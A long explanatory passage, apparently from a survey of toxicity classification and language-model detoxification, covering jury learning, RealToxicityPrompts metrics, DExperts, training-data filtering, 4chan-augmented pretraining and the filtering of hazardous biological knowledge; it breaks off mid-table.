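A developer who has kept every annotator's labels can postpone the choice of whose opinion counts. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which the user specifies a jury, for example six seats for women and six for men. The system is trained to predict how each annotator in the dataset would label a new post. It repeatedly fills the seats with randomly drawn annotators and averages their predicted votes for each draw. The verdict is the median of these averages, so one unusual draw has little effect.

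Suppose members of a targeted group would rate a post's toxicity at 0.8 on average, and non-members at 0.3. A jury with three of each gives 0.55, which counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.5. A jury with one member and five non-members gives 0.38, so the post counts as harmless. The user can switch between the two juries without retraining. The user chooses the jury's composition explicitly, so others can criticise the choice, whereas under majority vote the composition depends on who happened to sign up for the work.

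A simulated jury's verdict depends on how accurately the model predicts each juror's label. In the Arabic study, the predictions for different annotators tended to agree too often, so a simulated jury might be more unanimous than a real one. Choosing jurors by demographics can also miss the differences that affect their ratings. For posts in African American English, Sap and colleagues found no clear effect of the annotator's race on offensiveness ratings, so changing a jury's racial make-up might have little effect on the verdict, while changing its political make-up could have more.

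Muhumuza and colleagues call jury learning the natural next test for contested posts, but they couldn't try it on HateXplain because the dataset contains no information about the annotators' backgrounds. A developer who may want to use jury learning later has to collect this information during annotation, and should probably ask about annotators' beliefs as well as their demographics.

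## Toxicity classifiers used to fine-tune and steer language models

Once a classifier has learned from annotators' votes, developers can use its scores to change what a language model writes. Researchers developed the basic methods between 2019 and 2021, mostly on GPT-2, an OpenAI model that continues a piece of text and was not trained to follow instructions. *IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice now as pretraining a model and then training it on people's preferences between answers. The GPT-2 experiments are still useful because they are simple enough that one can trace a labelling error from the annotators to the model's sentences. Researchers also still use the test and measures from those experiments.

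### Twenty-five chances to be toxic

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues introduced the test in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). They took sentences from web pages linked on Reddit and scored them for toxicity with Perspective API. A random sample would have contained few toxic sentences, so they drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 prompts scored at least 0.5 and count as toxic, and the other 77,000 count as non-toxic.

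The model under test writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores them all. Gehman and colleagues report two numbers:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

If one continuation of a prompt scores 0.72 and the other 24 score below 0.4, the prompt enters the first average as 0.72 and counts as a failure in the second.

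On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. GPT-3, about 1,500 times larger, did no better, at 0.52 and 0.50. The non-toxic prompts that led to toxic text often ended with an opening quotation mark or with the start of a phrase such as "full of".

GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. If every continuation had the same chance p of doing so, then 1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.48, which gives a p of only 2.6%. The measure also magnifies false alarms. If Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of harmless continuations, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 0.22.

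Perspective probably flagged some harmless text as toxic. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 GPT-2 continuations themselves and agreed with Perspective on 80% of them, compared with 88% of 100 human-written documents. Jigsaw built Perspective for comments, not language model output, and later retraining changed its scores again.

### Further training on text with low scores

Some of GPT-2's training text was toxic. Perspective gave 4.3% of the documents a toxicity score of at least 0.5, and at least 40,000 documents had been shared on a forum that Reddit later quarantined. One remedy was to train the model further on less toxic text.

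Gehman and colleagues scored an open copy of GPT-2's training collection for toxicity and selected about 150,000 documents with low scores. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which repeated the procedure, describes these as the least toxic 2%. The model then continued training on these documents by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. The scores only determine which documents the model trains on. Training raises the probability of the words in those documents, and other words become less likely because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1.

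Toxicity probability fell from 0.48 to 0.23 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.88 to 0.59 on toxic ones, so the model still often continued toxic prompts with toxic text. Methods that need less compute had much smaller effects. On non-toxic prompts, blocking a list of swear words lowered the probability to 0.43, and control tokens lowered it to 0.44.

The lowest figure, 0.17, came from PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), which leaves the trained model's weights unchanged. As the model writes, PPLM repeatedly adjusts the model's internal state to lower a toxicity classifier's score. Each continuation took 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

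### Subtracting a toxic model

DExperts also works while the model generates text, but it uses two small language models instead of a classifier. Liu and colleagues made both by fine-tuning GPT-2 on comments from the Civil Comments dataset, selected by their toxicity labels. The "expert" was trained on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had called toxic, and the "anti-expert" on about 160,000 that at least half of the annotators had called toxic. Neither was trained on comments that only a minority had called toxic, so the method ignores much of the annotators' disagreement.

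At each step, all three models read the text so far and give every possible next token a logit, a raw score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. DExperts combines the three sets of logits first:

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z comes from the main model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert. α, usually 2, sets the strength. Both small models learned from news comments, so whatever is typical of news comments in general should mostly cancel out in the subtraction.

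Suppose the text so far is "My new neighbour is a complete" and there are only three candidates for the next word. The logits are invented:

| Next word | z | z⁺ | z⁻ | z + 2(z⁺ − z⁻) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 55% | 3% |
| stranger | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 33% | 86% |
| mystery | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 12% | 12% |

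The anti-expert gives "idiot" a logit 1.5 higher than the expert does, so the word's final logit falls by 3 and it becomes very unlikely to be chosen. In practice there are tens of thousands of candidates, and DExperts first discards those to which the main model assigns a low probability. Otherwise a nonsensical word could be chosen merely because the anti-expert gave it a lower logit than the expert did.

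On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, DExperts cut toxicity probability from 0.52 to 0.13, while further training on documents with low toxicity scores cut it to 0.36. Generating text with the expert alone cut it only to 0.46, so most of the benefit came from the contrast with the anti-expert. The method also worked on a small version of GPT-3 that Liu and colleagues could access only through OpenAI's web service, because it needs only the main model's output.

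DExperts made the text somewhat less natural. Liu and colleagues measured this by perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 25 means that the model predicts each token about as well as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely ones. A larger version of GPT-2 had a perplexity of 25 on the original continuations and 32 on those from DExperts.

Crowdworkers who compared pairs of continuations rated the one from DExperts less toxic 10% more often than they rated it more toxic. This advantage is smaller than the advantage in automatic scores, probably because two randomly chosen continuations are usually both harmless, while toxicity probability depends on the most toxic of 25 continuations.

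An anti-expert needs little data. DExperts reduced toxicity to about the same level as the best competing method with an anti-expert trained on about 650 toxic comments, which took three minutes on one graphics processor. A community could therefore build an anti-expert for its own definition of toxicity, but the labels of a few annotators could also affect everything a model writes.

### When the remaining alarms are false

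In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind asked whether people would notice the improvement. Starting with a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, they tried a training filter, an output filter and PPLM. The training filter removed documents that Perspective scored above a threshold, and the researchers trained a new model on the rest. At the strictest threshold, 0.05, only 22% of documents remained. The output filter had the model write up to four continuations and returned the first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified.

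| Intervention | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Both filters | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Welbl and colleagues then had 49 annotators judge 300 continuations from each model, with at least three annotators per continuation. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.48, which is about usual for toxicity labels. The annotators also rated the models' text as less toxic after the interventions, and they generally gave lower toxicity ratings to models with lower Perspective scores.

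After strong interventions, the annotators judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. This is expected when real toxicity becomes rare, because a classifier that is no worse than before will flag fewer toxic passages but about as many non-toxic ones.

The false alarms often involved the word "gay", which appeared in 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter. Lowering the score further would largely teach the model not to mention gay people. Welbl and colleagues doubt that it would make the text any less toxic to human readers.

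The strictest training filter also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, leaving it about as good as an unfiltered model a third of its size. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Predictions worsened more for text about some groups than others. The unfiltered model had predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered one did worse on those about women. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

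### African American English after detoxification

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) measured how detoxification affected dialects. Xu and colleagues applied four methods to GPT-2: further training on non-toxic text, PPLM, an output filter and GeDi, which, like DExperts, uses a small language model to adjust the probabilities of the next token. All four relied on Civil Comments labels. The researchers had dropped the comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators called toxic, so low agreement on individual comments can't account for the results.

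The models were tested on harmless tweets in African American English and on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, the kind typical of white Americans. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts what people wrote, so a rise means the model has become worse at the dialect.

Plain GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased the strength of GeDi, the ratio climbed to almost 400 at the strongest setting they plotted. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so the gap in loss grew less steeply, from about 1.1 to 6.0, though 6.0 is still a very large gap. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity.

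The difference also appeared in the text the models generated. Xu and colleagues gave the models the first half of a tweet about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. When the prompt was in white-aligned English, PPLM continued with the speaker trying to get the man to leave her alone. When the prompt was in African American English, PPLM changed the subject to heaven and Michigan. Crowdworkers found that every method changed the subject more often after prompts in African American English.

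Detoxification methods steer language models away from identity terms and African American English as well as from insults. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labels, which link both the terms and the dialect with toxicity.

The DExperts formula shows how strong the effect could be, though Xu and colleagues didn't test that method. If the anti-expert's logit for "finna", which means "going to" in African American English, is 1 higher than the expert's, the formula lowers the word's logit by 2. This divides its odds against an unaffected word by e², or about 7.4. Two such words in a sentence divide the odds by about 55. Further training has a similar effect if the classifier overestimates the dialect's toxicity, because few documents in the dialect are selected and the model gradually loses the ability to write it.

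The detoxification methods learned from news comments but were tested on tweets, and Xu and colleagues accept that this difference accounts for part of the decline in quality. It might also explain why African American English suffered more, if that dialect is rarer in news comments. But Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern with their training filter, which involved news comments only through Perspective's scores. The model's loss rose more on tweets in African American English than on those in white-aligned English. Biased scores are therefore the likelier cause, although neither team repeated its experiment with corrected labels, which would have settled the question.

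Perspective also overestimated how toxic the models were after prompts in African American English. For the filtered model, it gave a toxicity probability of 0.22 after tweets in the dialect and 0.14 after other tweets. Welbl and colleagues' annotators found no such gap. Their average ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, though each average is based on only 100 continuations.

A method can be unfair even if it barely changes perplexity. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter accepts every kind of text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most −(ln ε)/n. Suppose a filter rejected 99% of passages that mention women. The loss per token on a 100-token passage would rise by at most 0.05, which is easy to overlook, even though the model's output would almost never mention women.

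### Penalising the tokens that teach toxicity

Newer methods intervene at other points, but many still depend on Jigsaw's labels. IF-Guide, from Coalson and colleagues, targets the parts of the training data that make a model toxic. It starts with continuations from RealToxicityPrompts, sorted into toxic and harmless by their scores from Detoxify, an open classifier built on data from the Jigsaw contests. An influence function then estimates, without retraining, how much more likely the toxic continuations would become if a given training token were given slightly more weight. The method subtracts the same estimate for the harmless continuations, so that common words such as "the" don't rank high merely because they influence both kinds.

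Coalson and colleagues select up to 2% of the training tokens in this way, including the immediate neighbours of the most influential ones. They then train the model with a modified loss:

L = −Σ log P(ordinary tokens) + λ Σ log P(selected tokens)

The first part is the usual loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting ordinary tokens. The second part has the opposite sign, so it falls as the model makes the selected tokens less likely. Training this way worked far better than deleting influential documents, which reduced toxicity by no more than 10% in a preliminary test that removed up to a tenth of the data.

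The researchers graded the results with Detoxify and, separately, with ToxiGen-RoBERTa, a classifier trained on different data to detect subtler prejudice. The table gives toxicity probabilities for Pythia-1B, a small open model:

| Method | Uses Detoxify? | Graded by Detoxify | Graded by ToxiGen-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Training on human preferences | no | 0.43 | 0.41 |
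| Filtering the training data | yes | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IF-Guide | yes | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Filtering the data with Detoxify clearly beats training on preferences when Detoxify measures toxicity, but the two methods are level when ToxiGen-RoBERTa measures it. IF-Guide reduces toxicity most on both measures, but by a factor of nine under Detoxify and only 2.4 under ToxiGen-RoBERTa. Some of that difference may arise because subtle prejudice is harder to remove. The change in ranking is harder to explain unless Detoxify's scores are biased in favour of models it helped to clean.

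IF-Guide also made Pythia-1B worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 18.7 to 22.2. Applying it as further training after normal pretraining raised perplexity by at most 0.5%, so that is probably the better way to use it.

### Rewriting toxic passages

Deleting a toxic document also deletes whatever else it contains, so Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrite the text instead. They prompt a language model to restate a hateful passage harmlessly and use a smaller model trained on hateful text to steer its word choices, much as DExperts uses its anti-expert. When the smaller model gives certain words a much higher probability than the main model does, the method lowers the probability of those words. The reduction is larger when the two models' predictions differ more.

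The method produces several rewrites and ranks them by

λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)s

where t is Detoxify's toxicity score, s measures how close the rewrite is in meaning to the original, and λ is 0.5. A rewrite with a toxicity of 0.10 and a similarity of 0.80 gets 0.85. One with a toxicity of 0.02 that has lost more of the meaning, with a similarity of 0.60, gets 0.79 and loses.

After fine-tuning on the rewritten passages, GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18. Detoxify was used both to rank the rewrites and to grade the model, but this double role seems to matter less than in IF-Guide. A simpler version of the experiment, with one rewrite per passage and no ranking, gave 0.26. Adding three candidates and the ranking gave 0.28. Most of the improvement therefore came from suppressing words during the rewriting.

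Fine-tuning also made the text less varied, with the share of distinct three-word sequences in GPT-2 XL's output falling from 0.46 to 0.22. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the outputs can become template-like and that they did no systematic human evaluation. They also only fine-tuned existing models, so their results don't show what would happen if a developer rewrote a whole pretraining collection.

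### Optimising against the grader

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, make the classifier's score itself the target. A language model represents each token of a prompt as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Their method, TIDE, has the model write a continuation and gets its toxicity score from Perspective. It then nudges the embeddings at random in several directions and scores the continuation that follows from each nudge. From these it estimates which way toxicity increases:

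g = (1/N) Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] Uᵢ

X is the embeddings, Φ is the toxicity score of the resulting continuation, Uᵢ is one of N random nudges and μ is their size. A nudge that raises the score gets a positive weight, so moving the embeddings a small step against g should lower the score. TIDE repeats this until the score drops below 0.5, which took about three rounds on average for GPT-2 Large. The changes are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the same words.

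On the hardest prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, TIDE cut the share with at least one toxic continuation out of three from 64% to 0.3%. The drop is less remarkable than it looks because TIDE keeps going until the Perspective score is low enough, and the evaluation also uses Perspective. TIDE's average maximum toxicity was 0.156 (lower is better). Two older methods scored slightly better, but their text was less fluent. Saglam and Kalogerias point out that TIDE has access to Perspective, and they add a check with Detoxify, on which TIDE also does better. But Detoxify was trained on labels of the same kind, so it may well share Perspective's mistakes, and neither check used human raters.

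In the same experiment, DExperts lowered the share of failures only from 64% to 56%. The prompts were harder than in the original study, and the models nearly always chose the most likely next word, which makes their output harder to steer. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, got a far better result when they repeated the DExperts experiment on GPT-2 Small. All its continuations of ordinary RealToxicityPrompts scored as safe, compared with about 96% without DExperts. They generated only one continuation per prompt, which is a much easier test than generating 25.

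Surana and colleagues also tried prompts designed to elicit prejudice without slurs. They again scored the continuations with Perspective, which rated 98.5% of them safe. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, so some of the continuations it rated safe may still be prejudiced.

### Other graders

Much current work still uses the older RealToxicityPrompts test. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) uses its hardest prompts to evaluate a new way of changing a model's internal representations on four models, including GPT-2 Medium. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) focus on attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another, and alter only those that cause toxic output. They tested on sets that include implicit hate and report up to 5.34% more toxicity reduction than earlier methods.

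Researchers now have alternatives to the Jigsaw family. *Optimus* (2025) turns a chat model's tendency to refuse toxic requests into a classifier, which reached an average F1 of 90.3% on toxic text, against 70% for Perspective. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions recognised toxic sentences better than their base versions did, and uses that ability to have models correct themselves. However well a model recognises toxicity, letting it grade its own corrections brings back the earlier problem. It would be safer to grade with a classifier that wasn't used in the detoxification and was trained on different labels, and to have people read the passages on which the two classifiers disagree.

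## Removing flagged text before pretraining

Developers can remove toxic text before training starts, whereas steering and fine-tuning act on a model that has already learned from it. Welbl and colleagues deleted every document that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Google, DeepMind and Cohere have described filtering of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues point out that it happens before any model exists, so the model can't learn from a document that the classifier flagged by mistake.

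### Word lists and long documents

The crudest filter is a word list. C4 excludes every web page that contains any entry from a public list of obscene words. A word list needs no labels and very little computing power, but it ignores context, so it removes sex education pages along with pornography.

A classifier can take context into account, but most toxicity classifiers were trained on comments, which are much shorter than web pages. To test Perspective API on web pages, *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) split each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score. Longer pages have more scores to take the highest from, so they are more likely to be wrongly flagged. The same problem affects the 25 continuations in RealToxicityPrompts, where taking the highest score also makes a false alarm more likely.

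### Less toxic output, weaker detection

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues measured how a toxicity filter affects a model's other abilities in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They took a version of C4 without the word-list filter, removed all text that Perspective scored above a threshold, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest. They repeated this for five thresholds and also tried an inverse filter, which removes the text with the lowest toxicity scores. Before each test, they fine-tuned every model on that test's training examples, so the remaining differences came from pretraining.

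The last column shows the average change in question answering, in percent, compared with the unfiltered model:

| Text removed | Share of C4 kept | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |

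The models trained on the most heavily filtered data generated the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxic text. The model trained with the inverse filter was the best at identifying it on every dataset. Perspective scored both the training text and the models' output, so the fall in toxic output may be overstated. The identification tests used labels from other sources, so they don't have this problem.

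Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered models may have answered questions less well because they had less text to learn from. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because scores rose when the inverse filter removed 8% of the text but fell when the 0.9 threshold removed 5%. Differences of about a point could be chance, but scores fell steadily from one threshold to the next.

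Part of the explanation may be that text with high toxicity scores is often good text. In the Pile, another large collection, books had more profanity and sexual content than other sources, but also some of the best-edited prose. Leaving the books out lowered toxic output by 6.2%, but also lowered performance on question answering by 2.7% and on toxicity recognition by 1.3%. A quality filter, which keeps text that resembles sources such as Wikipedia and books, had the opposite effect to a toxicity filter. It improved question answering and toxicity recognition but made the models' output more toxic. If a developer applies both filters, their effects may therefore partly cancel out.

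### Adding 4chan to the training data

If a filtered model is worse at recognising toxicity, it might also be harder to correct after pretraining. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding toxic text to the training data. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and the researchers trained each model twice from different random starting points.

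They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. They put an instruction to be respectful in the prompt. They also tried steering, which finds directions in the model's internal activity that separate toxic from harmless text and pushes the activity away from the toxic side while the model writes. They steered 30 attention heads at three strengths. They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions, and separately trained them on preferences between answers.

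The table compares the models trained with 0% and 10% 4chan data. The toxicity figures are Perspective scores from 0 to 100 for the models' continuations of prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). ToxiGen's prompts are about minority groups. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RTP, 0% | RTP, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
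|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Instruction fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
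| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained partly on 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the model trained only on C4, but after every treatment it was less toxic. The benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan text. Above that, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the C4-only model.

The steering results need some care because the same strength raised the two models' losses by different amounts. Strong steering raised the loss of the 10% model by 0.61, to a perplexity of about 25, and that of the 0% model by only 0.28, to a perplexity of about 18. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 10% model and strong steering of the 0% model, which gave similar losses of 2.85 and 2.88. At those settings, the 10% model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts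 (14.3 against 13.3). The preference-training results are more convincing because the two models had almost equal losses and the 10% model was much less toxic on both sets of prompts.

### Why a familiar concept might be easier to suppress

Li and colleagues suggest that a model learns a clearer concept of toxicity when it sees more examples of it. A language model has to represent many more concepts than its internal state has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. The researchers measure the overlap for concept i as

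Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is the concept's direction, scaled to a length of 1, and the maximum is over all other concepts j. If toxicity overlaps with, say, informal writing by 0.8, then moving the model's activity one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from informal writing. Suppressing toxicity would then damage the model's ability to chat. If the overlap were 0.2, the damage would be much smaller.

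In a test of the idea, a tiny model had to store 12 patterns in four dimensions. Patterns that were rare in its training data overlapped more with the others, and the overlap fell as they became more common.

The evidence for the 1-billion-parameter models is less direct. The researchers fitted each attention head with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's activity alone whether people had labelled a text as toxic. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in models trained on 25% 4chan data than in those trained on none, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002). More heads also had unusually high accuracy, which matters because steering uses only the most accurate heads. But a probe can be accurate even if the model's direction for toxicity overlaps with other concepts.

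The researchers also trained probes on Jigsaw's labels and listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's direction for toxicity. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the model trained only on C4 and about 11 for the one trained on 25% 4chan data. The first list includes "Gay", and the second includes "Jew", "Jews" and "stupid". Steering a model away from such a direction might make it avoid mentioning gay people or Jews, and Perspective's toxicity scores wouldn't show that.

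The experiment also can't show how much of the benefit came from toxicity itself. The researchers treated all of 4chan as toxic and all of C4 as clean instead of labelling individual passages. But 4chan posts are also short, informal and argumentative, and adding them gave the model more text in total. A third set of models, trained with harmless forum posts in place of 4chan, would have helped to separate these explanations.

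The models were small, too, and scored only 31% to 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%, so the results may not hold for much larger models. The researchers also attacked the models with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the model trained without 4chan data and 38.5% of the time on the one trained with 10% 4chan data. The difference is 15 prompts out of 200, which could be chance.

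Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share of 4chan text by experiment, and they don't recommend 25%. Their results are a good reason not to assume that deleting toxic text will make the finished model less toxic.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Filtering has worked better when the goal was to keep a model from learning particular facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted to release models that anyone could download but that knew little about biological weapons. They tested the models on harmless but related biology questions rather than on truly dangerous knowledge.

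EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* combined a word list with a classifier to filter training data. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 papers on the subject being filtered, which gave a list of about 6,000 terms, according to the project's summary. Any document with two or more of these terms went to a classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word list caught, which was 8.4% of the main training documents.

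The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered text. These models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but far worse on the hazardous ones. They tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 300 million tokens of relevant papers. The models still resisted this fine-tuning after 10,000 steps, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining.

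Filtering gives limited protection. When the researchers put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could use the information in it. An attacker with suitable papers could also train the model for longer, although good data may be hard to get. The test questions and accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to produce, by their developers' estimate.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic report a smaller effect. They removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on the rest. They kept the number of documents equal by drawing the filtered set from a larger pool, so a shortage of text can't explain the results. Accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, while performance on harmless subjects did not drop significantly.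 Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues correctly describe this as a 33% reduction, but that sounds larger than 2.9 percentage points. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions from the same test, so Anthropic's model may have had little hazardous knowledge to lose.

Anthropic's experiment also shows that a classifier can do well on a labelled test set and still make a poor filter. The team compared six classifiers on documents that a language model had written to be clearly harmful or harmless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, with an F1 of 0.96. It was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the team used a small fine-tuned classifier, with an F1 of 0.94, and tried Claude as a second check on what the small one flagged. The second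 check made the filter worse, and the model trained on the result did slightly better on the hazardous subjects than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents. A developer can avoid this problem by testing classifiers on pages from the collection they will filter.

It is hard to know how widely companies filter their training data. OpenAI says it filtered harmful text, especially about biological weapons, from an open-weight model's training data. But Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about this.

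### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter can also act on single tokens. Rathi and Radford, who found that this did less damage to neighbouring knowledge than removing whole documents, tried two versions in their medical experiment. In the first, called loss masking, the model reads the flagged tokens but doesn't learn to predict them:

L = −Σ mₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 if the classifier flagged it and 1 otherwise. In the second version, the researchers also replaced each flagged token with a marker, so the model never saw the original token.

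Labelling single tokens by hand would take too long, so the researchers labelled them using another language model's internal activity. They found 600 features in that activity that respond to medical text, and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. For neighbouring tokens, one feature was enough, so the method could mark whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label the whole collection.

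Rathi and Radford measured how much medical ability each method removed by estimating the computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about 1/30 of the original amount after document filtering and 1/7,000 after token replacement. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. Their token classifier was less accurate than their document classifier, with an F1 of 0.89 against 0.94 on web text, but each of its mistakes affected only a word or a phrase.

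Token filtering also made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions and answer all others. After this training, the model that had never seen the medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Nobody has shown that these results carry over to toxicity. Loss masking looks like the more promising version, because insults would stay in the model's context, where it could learn how people respond to them, but it would not be trained to generate them. There is some reason for optimism because IF-Guide, which penalises tokens instead of ignoring them, reduced toxicity far more than deleting documents did.

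### Removing a manner of speech

Filtering seems to keep knowledge out of a model, but it doesn't reliably make the model less toxic after further training. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text, and found that these didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models trained on unfiltered data. Their explanation is that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, whereas toxicity is a tendency that requires no precise knowledge. A model can't easily work out the steps of a laboratory protocol that was missing from its training data, but it can form an insult from common words such as "your", "painting" and "stupid" even if that data contained no insults.

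Rathi and Radford give a related reason. To refuse medical questions, their filtered model only had to detect that the words were unfamiliar. They found that their filtered models could tell medical text from other text but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, which supports this explanation. Toxic comments, by contrast, consist mostly of words that appear often in the model's harmless training text, so it has to recognise how the writer is using them.

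The explanation is plausible, and it fits the model that Li and colleagues trained without any 4chan data, which still averaged 41.4 for toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts. But O'Brien and colleagues present it as speculation, and no team has applied the same filter to both kinds of text in models of the same size. The two kinds also overlap. For example, the meaning of a coded slur is a fact about language, but a model may not learn it if a filter removes the forums where people use the slur. The model could then fail to recognise the slur in a user's message, which might partly explain the weaker detection that Longpre and colleagues found.

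The effect of filtering also depends on what the developer does after pretraining. If the developer releases the model without further training, a toxicity filter should make its output less toxic, as Longpre and colleagues found. If the developer plans to use steering or preference training, the same filter could make the final model worse. The case for filtering out hazardous knowledge is stronger in both situations, particularly for models that people can download and modify.

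### Discussing harm and doing harm

Some of the damage from filtering comes from labels that treat a page about suicide prevention like a page that encourages suicide. Mendu and colleagues replaced the two usual categories with three. "Toxic" pages promote or carry out a harm, "topical" pages discuss one, and "safe" pages have nothing to do with it. They apply the categories separately to five kinds of harm, for example:

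| Kind of harm | Topical | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
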